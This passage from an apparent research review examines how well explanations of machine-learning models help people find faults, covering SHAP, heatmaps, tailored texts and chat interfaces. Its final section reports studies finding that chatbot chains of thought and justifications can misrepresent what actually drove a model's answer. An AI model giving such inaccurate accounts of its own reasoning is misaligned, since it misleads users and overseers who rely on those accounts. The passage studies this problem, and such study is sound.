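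*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation methods to show that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease. The models seemed accurate but failed on scans from new hospitals. Anyone who knew how researchers had assembled the training scans had reason to suspect a problem, because the method created what DeGrave and colleagues call "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. If most of the infected patients' scans come from one hospital and most of the others from elsewhere, a model can score well just by recognising the hospital. DeGrave and colleagues add that a good score on outside data isn't enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease.

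### What data scientists made of the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanations to examine an unfamiliar model. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation of it. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

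The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into the exercise. They gave participants credit for showing any confusion or suspicion, or for saying that the matter needed more testing.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit current incomes | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
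| A tenth of the high earners have a made-up age of 38 | 4 |
| The data contain the same information about education twice | 3 |
| The bands for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| The data list federal employees under three different names | 1 |

The two problems that most participants noticed are ones a data scientist could spot from general experience, without reading a chart closely. Participants noticed the other four problems 11 times out of a possible 44. They nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the charts made people more or less likely to notice the problems.

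Many participants used the charts to explain oddities away. The made-up ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the age chart. One participant remarked that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and wasn't sure why, but concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a few statistical checks, which matched SHAP's results for age because they used the same faulty data as the model, and gave the highest possible confidence rating.

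Participants also trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed that the software displayed them for a reason. Two others instead lost interest in the tool, one because it was unclear how SHAP calculated its scores. Some of the charts had different scales, which one participant called a "cardinal sin", but many others didn't notice and misjudged how much each feature had contributed.

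Kaur and colleagues then ran an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They asked participants what the score on each chart represented.

| Description of the score | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature's effect | Chart of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
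| Repeated the label on the axis | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Some people who only repeated the label may have understood more than they wrote, because it's hard to define a Shapley value in a text box. The last row is more worrying because participants in this group often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data.

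For 97 of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they found the explanations just as reasonable, voiced no more suspicions and were no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all survey participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Some relied on the performance figures and their own intuition. Others made up stories to fit the charts. For example, one participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they inherit assets. Charts can reassure professionals without helping them, as some explanations did in the fraud-review experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

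People who had used machine learning for longer answered more questions about the charts correctly and were less willing to deploy the model. They also tended to have less confidence in the explanations and in the model, but these relationships were weak (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27), and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis. Participants who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so self-assessment was a better guide to accuracy here than in many of the prediction experiments.

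People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than SHAP users read theirs. The two groups' charts described different models and came from different software, so the additive model's simpler structure may not be the only reason for the advantage.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

In Kaur and colleagues' exercise, the faults were in the data. Adebayo, who had led the tests with scrambled networks, later studied faults in the model with Muelly and other colleagues. In their 2022 paper, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the scans. They ask whether explanations could reveal this to her.

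The researchers trained networks to judge the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds from photographs. In each case they added a cue (a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. To test whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to new images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these images to the cue's class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

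The researchers tested four heatmap methods and used SSIM to measure how alike two heatmaps were. Two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. In it, "Three methods" refers to plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which had similar scores.

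| What the researchers compared | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known cue:* the faulty network's heatmap for an image with the cue, and a map of the cue alone (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| *Unknown cue:* the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps for images without the cue (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
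| *False alarm:* the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps for images with the cue (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

So an engineer who suspects that a network relies on a tag, and picks an X-ray that has one, will usually see the tag marked on the heatmap. But the heatmap may also mark the tag if the network is sound. Heatmaps from the sound networks, which didn't rely on tags, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map of the tag alone. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues later found for watermarks. Blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it.

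Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps for images without the cue give an engineer no reliable warning. Their figures clearly support this for Guided Backpropagation, which produced almost the same heatmaps for faulty and sound networks. For the other three methods, the heatmaps were only weakly similar, but the difference would be of little use to the engineer because she has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

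The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. An engineer chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images that contain it. The software finds the pattern that these images share inside the network and measures how strongly a class's score responds to it. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the faulty and sound networks looked alike. They also tested a method that lists the training images that most influenced an output. It revealed a network's reliance on the tag only if the engineer started from a tagged test image, because the list then filled up with other tagged images. Both methods therefore require the engineer to think of the right cue first.

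### Two hundred people judge a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The results therefore don't describe engineers alone.

Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a classifier for use. The researchers warned only one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

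| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group conclusively rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores did so after being warned. Concept scores may have worked better than the heatmaps because they can name the cue, so the reader doesn't have to recognise it in a picture.

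The explanations had some effect on people who received no warning. Those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, meaning they would recommend it, while all three groups who saw explanations gave it a neutral 3. The groups shown heatmaps or concept scores still gave the sound model a 4, so they seem to have noticed some difference between the two models. The group shown influential training images rated both models equally lower, which suggests that they became more doubtful in general rather than that they found the fault. A neutral rating might lead a careful team to run more tests, but it wouldn't by itself keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

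### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores were hard to interpret and that researchers couldn't compare them across types of explanation. In a simple task with hearts and ovals, they replaced perfect heatmaps with random noise. The score on the measure for known cues fell only from 1.00 to 0.965, although the noise contained no information about the network.

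They proposed using software in place of the engineer. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which type of network had produced it. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each type and tested it on the other 30, where guessing would be right half the time.

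| Explanation | Correct answers, flat shapes | Correct answers, three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier could often identify a faulty network even from pictures that didn't contain the cue or belong to the class the cue had marked. With heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time on such pictures, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the heatmaps that would help a person.

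This counts against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't show that engineers can find such a cue. No people took part, and the classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled faulty or sound, in which the faulty ones all relied on the same cue used in the test. An engineer with a single suspicious network has no such examples to learn from. The two papers largely agree on what people can see unaided.

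Software may still be the better way to use heatmaps for this purpose. The program that found the blue padding around the aeroplanes needed no labelled networks, because it only sorted one network's heatmaps into groups and left the researchers to work out what each group had in common. It would help less with blur or poor contrast, which heatmaps can't mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search the data for such cues without using explanations. Its "detectives" are models that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 scans in a dataset from the rest, that property could serve as a shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. As the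 heatmap studies would suggest, this method is also limited because somebody has to choose which properties to test.

### How practitioners use explanations now

In a recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71 per cent had used feature attribution in the project they described, and together they named 16 such techniques. Their most common aims were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (59 per cent each), followed by debugging (53 per cent). Only 9 per cent mentioned complying with regulations.

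Forty-four per cent of the engineers reported that explanations had helped significantly, and another 32 per cent that they had helped moderately. But many didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, which makes it hard for them to decide between two methods that disagree. Forty-four per cent found it hard to explain the results to end users, and 38 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Only 12 per cent had tested their explanations on users. The most common check, used by 44 per cent, was to compare an explanation with what experts already knew. This check favours explanations that look sensible, as does choosing between explanations by intuition.

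Satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were enthusiastic about tools they misread. The finding that 76 per cent of respondents found explanations helpful is therefore good evidence that practitioners like explanations, but much weaker evidence that they use them to find faults.

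Engineers also use explanations to communicate with colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They distinguish people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use their results. The interviewees said explanations helped these colleagues compare their ideas of how a model works, and build trust within the company as well as in the model. This division of labour could help with unknown cues, because a radiologist who has never trained a network may see that a mark on a scan has no medical meaning. It also tempts engineers to use charts that persuade a product manager, even if the charts don't accurately show how the model works.

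In work on a debugging tool that adapts to its user, Brachman and colleagues found that even engineers needed different kinds of explanation depending on their background and what they were trying to do. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems, cites this finding.

### Engineers and lay users side by side

Very few studies have shown the same explanations to people with and without technical training. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, while another displayed only numbers without explaining what they meant.

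Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, though for different reasons. People with an AI background associated the numbers with logical, algorithmic reasoning, even when they couldn't work out what the values stood for. People without one tended to take their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The data scientist who assumed there must be a reason the software displayed SHAP values made much the same mistake.

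In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten experts try a program that lets people train models without writing code. It offers three kinds of explanation: KernelSHAP, a chart of how the output changes with one feature, and a ranking of features by how much worse the model performs when the software shuffles their values. All 20 participants managed to produce and analyse the ranking, 18 the chart and 16 the KernelSHAP explanation. These figures mostly show that the program is easy to use. The researchers didn't test whether participants could predict the model's output or find a fault in it.

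Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts did and tended to trust the system more. Experts more often complained that the explanations were incomplete or lacked detail. The study was small, so the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), and answers to the trust questionnaire were too inconsistent across questions to give a reliable score. Abarca and colleagues also write that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable, but every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group.

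The direction of the difference fits Kaur and colleagues' survey, in which people with more machine learning experience were slightly more sceptical. More experienced participants also answered more of the survey's questions correctly, which is the closest thing to evidence that engineers learn more than others from the same chart. But the survey excluded people with no machine learning experience, and its questions tested whether participants could read the charts, not whether they could tell where the model would fail.

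## Studies of explanations tailored to the reader

A bank that sends every reader the same chart ignores the fact that an applicant, a loan officer and an engineer want to know different things. Many researchers therefore recommend tailoring, which means fitting an explanation to a particular reader. In Ben's case, the bank could change four things:

- which features it shows, for example by leaving out his age because he can't change it
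- the form, by replacing the bar chart with a paragraph or with past applicants who resemble him
- the wording and context, by turning database labels into plain English and adding some background on how lenders decide
- his chance to ask questions, by putting the explanation in a chat window

Any of these could help Ben understand why the bank refused him, or just make the refusal easier to accept. Ratings alone can't distinguish these effects, so the most important studies also tested what readers could do.

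### Charts, text or examples

People don't always prefer the kind of explanation they understand best. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) tested charts and written explanations with experts and lay users. The lay users preferred the charts but did significantly worse with them than with the written explanations. They understood more from charts combined with text than from charts alone, and found the combination no harder to use.

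*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) measured only which explanations people preferred. Its 455 online participants made 4,970 comparisons, each time seeing a neural network's answer with two explanations and choosing the one they thought better. For photographs, people chose similar training examples in 89.6 per cent of the comparisons that included them. People also preferred examples for heartbeat recordings (84.8 per cent) and spoken words (70.9 per cent). For short texts, they preferred LIME's coloured words (70.4 per cent).

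Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that heatmaps lost votes because they sometimes mark things that people wouldn't consider important, such as the sky around an aeroplane. But if a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, an engineer needs to know about this fault, and a preference vote counts against an explanation for revealing it.

The choice of examples can also determine whether readers notice an error. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge a classifier's readings of handwritten numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script. The classifier had misread half of the 36 numerals. With each answer, participants saw three training examples of the numeral the classifier named. One group saw the examples closest to the image, and the other saw examples typical of the named numeral, especially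 in the strokes that LIME and a related method had marked as important.

Showing people the training examples closest to an input can hide a classifier's mistake. Suppose the classifier reads a badly written 6 as a 5. The closest 5s in the training data will be odd ones that look like a 6, so the answer seems reasonable. Typical 5s make the mismatch obvious. People who saw typical examples rated the classifier's wrong answers as less correct than people who saw the closest ones did (2.49 versus 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5). Both groups rated its right answers about the same (4.33 and 4.35), so typical examples hadn't simply made people more suspicious. Nobody judged the numerals without examples, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

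The examples that received so many votes in the preference study were also the closest matches. People may well have preferred the kind of example that makes errors harder to see, though nobody has compared the two kinds on the same photographs.

### What the reader knows about the task

Readers can only judge a reason if they know something about the subject. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested four common types of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which participants felt they knew something about, and predicting which trees grow in a stretch of forest, which they felt they knew little about. They checked whether each type improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when the model was uncertain, and led them to trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations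 did none of these things. On the more familiar task, signed feature scores did best, while counterfactuals, which supposedly resemble the way people explain things to each other, didn't seem to help people judge when to trust the model.

An explanation could include background knowledge that lay readers lack. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, reports an experiment, first published in 2022, with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. They advised a fictional customer, Marianne, about SHAP scores for the price of her car insurance. Some versions of the page added context about the model, the insurance business and outside influences on the price. Some let participants explore how the price would change if one fact about Marianne were different. Participants then judged 22 statements,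 such as whether a feature had raised the price, while they could still see the page.

| Version | Correct answers (out of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Context and exploration both clearly raised satisfaction. Context also raised the number of correct answers by a little over one on average, but this gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration had no clear effect on the number of correct answers. Bove concludes that both additions "improve the intelligibility" of feature scores, but the experiment establishes an improvement only in satisfaction, not in understanding.

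An earlier experiment, reported in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), found the reverse. In it, 199 participants studied an algorithm for university admissions. Interactive pages, which let people change an application and see the resulting decision, improved their scores on a test of understanding but took longer to use. Pages that revealed the algorithm's inner workings also improved scores, but by less. Neither kind of page affected trust.

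Bove suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any effort pleases them, which could explain the higher satisfaction. The studies may have found different effects on understanding because they tested it differently. Cheng and colleagues wanted people to be able to predict how changing an application would affect the decision, and changing applications is good practice for that. Bove's questions were mostly about how to read the scores on Marianne's page, which people could answer without trying other values.

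### Feature scores retold in words

Language models have made it easy to write a separate explanation for every reader. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents software that sends SHAP scores to one of OpenAI's models, which explains them in text. A developer can supply plain names for the features and some background on the task, choose a language, and specify a general or an expert reader.

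Five lay people and two doctors rated explanations of a model that detects liver disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lay people's average rating was 1.55 for a chart alone, 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with a tailored one. The doctors, who could already understand the chart, gave average ratings of 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and preferred short texts. With only seven participants, these ratings are very weak evidence, and nobody tested what the participants had understood.

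Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, give the language model a larger role. It receives a few LIME explanations of other cases, estimates the feature scores for a new case itself, and describes them in a paragraph. The cases came from fitness-tracker data that software had sorted into "positive" and "negative" well-being. Of the 56 people who rated the results, 39 worked or studied in science and technology. At first, 25 of them saw only a LIME chart and 31 saw only a paragraph. On a scale from −3 to 3, the rating for practical quality was 0.17 for the chart and 0.46 for the paragraph, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When everyone then saw both side by side, the ratings were −0.16 for the chart and 1.00 for the paragraph. The clear preference for text appeared only when people could compare it with the chart, but a bank's customer usually receives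 just one explanation.

In the largest and most recent of these studies, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP, LIME and a heatmap, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and they rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. Many participants weren't clearly lay users, since 59 per cent said they used such tools at least weekly.

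There are two reasons to doubt that these gains came from a better understanding of the models. First, participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the one example in the paper is about 200 words long. The text may have saved people time on the chart, or many may have read little of it.

Second, the texts did more than explain the charts. The example accompanied a heatmap of a circuit board and ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, a result from the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues. That result is a good reason to trust the tool, but it does not explain how the model judges a circuit board. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention such improvements where it could. Ratings of understanding rose more for this heatmap than for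 any other chart. Truss and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance before using such texts for important decisions.

### How a clearer text can mislead

A short explanation has to leave something out. Suppose the bank tells Ana that it approved her mainly because of her high income and that her clean payment record also helped. This matches her Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.30 but omits the joint bonus, so she can't tell that the bank would have refused her with only one of the two advantages. The bank could instead write that it approved her because she had both and would have refused her with only one. This explanation is just as short and would prepare her much better for a missed payment, but the bank would have to run the model again to write it, not just reword her chart.

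The first text could even be false. At the bank where a clean record lowers Ana's score from 1.0 to 0.9, her chart also shows 0.40 and 0.30. A language model given only the chart can't detect that the record lowered her score, and would probably write that it helped. Ana might wonder what a bar labelled "0.30" means, but a sentence saying her record helped gives her no reason to question it.

Language models also add reasons that the scores don't contain. In the liver example, SHAP showed that a blood enzyme called AST had raised the patient's predicted risk by 0.30. The language model added that the patient's AST level was far above normal, which suggested possible liver damage. This reason is medically sensible, but it didn't come from the classifier. The text could have been the same if the classifier had learned to use AST because of a quirk in one laboratory's records. A doctor reading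 it would wrongly think that the classifier used the same medical reasoning she does.

A text about the fitness data also went beyond the scores by suggesting that someone's low step count "may be contributing to their negative well-being". The scores were meant to show why the software had put that hour of data in the "negative" group, not what had affected the person.

Good writing is no sign of accuracy either. Paraschou and colleagues compared the language model's ranking of features with LIME's for 20 cases. The rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.92) when Llama 3 had several LIME explanations to learn from, but were unrelated (0.01) when it had none. Yet the texts it wrote without examples contained no grammatical errors, while those it wrote with several examples averaged almost one each.

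### Explanations without information

People sometimes accept a reason without checking whether it contains any information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested whether people at a photocopier would let someone else go first. More people agreed when the person asking said they had to make copies, which explained nothing, than when they gave no reason. The empty reason helped only with small favours, not when the person asking had many pages to copy.

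Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave real explanations, empty ones or none. Empty explanations produced similar trust to real ones, but groups of about ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), Shymanski, Brue and Sen found in 2025 that people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on.

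The photocopier experiment gives some reason to expect that people examine explanations more carefully when more is at stake, and a refused loan matters more to Ben than a recipe suggestion does to a laboratory volunteer. But he would still need some way to tell an empty explanation from a real one, which is harder when the text is full of his own figures.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-written accounts of SHAP scores help with a task. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote texts about 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The same two models then acted as the readers. They always saw the input data and the forecast, and usually the SHAP scores.

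| Task | Correct without a text | Correct with a text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with a text about a different week) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if its three most influential inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from normal data was reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
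| Recognise that a forecast from distorted data was unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically clear. For that task, the researchers replaced recent consumption with figures that were wrong for the season, such as very low use in winter. The texts described the resulting scores as if nothing were wrong, and readers called 85 per cent of these forecasts reliable, up from 70 per cent. They also called slightly more of the normal forecasts reliable, so the texts seem to have made forecasts more convincing regardless of their quality.

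Lukassen and colleagues conclude that such texts serve more as cues to trust than as decision aids, and that the mere presence of text raises confidence. Their evidence that any text raises confidence is thin. In the second experiment, readers' confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the right text. With a text about a different week, it rose to 3.90, which was a borderline result (p = 0.051).

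The lack of human participants is also a serious limitation. A language model can read a table of SHAP scores without help, so it gains little from a text that puts the table into words. Many lay users can't read the table and might gain more from the text, but they would also be less able to check it against the scores.

### Letting readers ask questions

In a conversation, readers can choose what to find out. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. About three-quarters had no background in machine learning. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Three more groups got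 the same explanations through a chat.

In the basic chat, participants chose from a menu of questions. A second version adapted to each participant by asking about the three facts that had mattered most to their first decision, then steering the conversation towards how the AI treated those facts. In a third version, which the researchers added after registering their plan, participants could type anything and GPT-4 replied.

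| Explanations | Average time (minutes) | Correct final decisions | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Basic chat | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

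All four interfaces clearly increased over-reliance (last column). People who saw only the recommendation gave up a correct answer in 43 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 89 per cent for those who chatted with GPT-4. Only the basic chat also clearly improved people's use of good advice (fourth column). The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance. Every group would have done better by copying the AI on all ten applications.

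He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chat gave people "a better understanding" of the AI than the dashboard did, but they found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood it, and they report that this hypothesis failed. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups with explanations on the study's one objective measure. That measure is doubtful because it compares the three facts that participants named as most important to their own decision with SHAP's ranking. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

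He et al. suspect that the smoother conversation made people feel they understood more than they did. They also mention a more encouraging result for an earlier system, TalkToModel, which most participants preferred and which improved their performance.

### Where tailoring improved a tested ability

Sorting the experiments by what the researchers changed shows how rarely ratings and tests agree.

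| Change | Tested ability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to charts | Lay users understood more | No loss in ease of use |
| Typical examples instead of the closest ones | People recognised more of the classifier's errors | Not the basis of the claimed benefit |
| Trying other inputs (university admissions) | Better understanding | No change in trust |
| Trying other inputs (car insurance) | No gain | Higher satisfaction |
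| Background information (car insurance) | Gain just short of significance | Higher satisfaction |
| Chat instead of a dashboard | No clear gain, and more over-reliance with GPT-4 | No clear change in trust |
| Feature scores retold in words | Not tested on people | Higher ratings, most clearly beside the bare chart |

The first three changes, which improved a tested ability, all gave people a way to correct a first impression, which retelling the same scores in friendlier words does not. People could use the text to correct a misreading of the chart, the typical examples to notice a bad match, and the admissions page to see at once whether a guess about the algorithm was right.

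Even these successes don't show that different readers need different explanations. That would take an experiment in which one version works better for lay users and another works better for experts. Typical examples might also help people who read Kannada, and interactive pages might suit admissions officers as well as applicants. Szymanski and colleagues combined text with charts in search of a single explanation that would narrow the gap between lay users and experts. The lay people and doctors who rated the liver explanations, seven in all, also agreed on the order and put the tailored text first. An organisation might therefore do more good by improving its standard explanation than by writing several versions of it.

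Of all these experiments, the loan study came closest to tailoring explanations to the individual, because one of its chats discussed each participant's own reasons. People who used that chat did no better than people who used the basic one. They got 64 per cent of their final decisions right, compared with 67 per cent for the basic chat, and they gave up their own correct answers about as often.

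## Experiments on explanations that chatbots give of their own answers

Suppose Ben's bank replaced its model with a chatbot that reads each application and writes a decision, and he asked it why it had refused him. It might reply that his missed payments made the loan too risky. He would find this much easier to read than a bar chart. But a feature score comes from a calculation on the model, such as running it again with a different payment record, and the language models that put SHAP scores into words had those scores to work from. The chatbot writes its reply the way it writes any other text, by adding one likely word after another to the conversation so far, without consulting a record of what drove the refusal. Its reason may be correct, but nothing in this procedure guarantees it.

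A chatbot can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or write a justification afterwards. Only the justification is strictly a post-hoc explanation. It comes too late to influence the answer, and the chatbot generates it to fit the answer already given. Reasoning written first can affect the answer, which is a good reason to expect it to be more accurate, but it can still leave out what mattered. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that chains of thought can misrepresent the factors that determined a model's prediction.

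### Predicting the answer to a related question

GPT-4 once answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when researchers asked, GPT-4 said it wasn't. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests for cases like this with a form of counterfactual simulation for free-text explanations.

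For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related yes-or-no questions. Human judges, who had passed a qualifying exam, decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common knowledge only to fill in what the explanation left out. The judges found no implied answer for about four in ten questions, and the researchers excluded these. For the rest, the researchers calculated how often the implied answer matched the answer from the model that gave the explanation.

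| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Justification after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

About one prediction in five was therefore wrong, even though the judges made predictions only when the explanation seemed to make the answer clear. Having the models write their reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. Predictions matched the models' answers more often (85 to 93 per cent) when the models had to choose the better of two replies to an online post, but in that test GPT-4 did the judging instead of people.

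People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logical. These ratings barely correlated with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.01 and 0.02). Raters' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.38), so careless rating can't account for the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training chatbots to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations better at predicting what the chatbot will do.

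The test had no round without explanations, so it can't show whether the judges learned anything from them. Someone who knows GPT-4's answer that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca might make the same guess about pork belly without reading the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) added such a round in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 student volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. In a later round, the students also saw GPT-4's explanation. Most of the students used chatbots regularly, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

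The changed questions came from seven methods. In three, a language model wrote a related question. The other four made more controlled edits, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?", and a question about whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan might be changed to begin "If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher".

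| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote a related question (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |
| An "if" clause reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| A related term replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| A stronger or weaker word replaced one such as "all" | 82% | 84% |
| One or two background facts were added | 76% | 82% |
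| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

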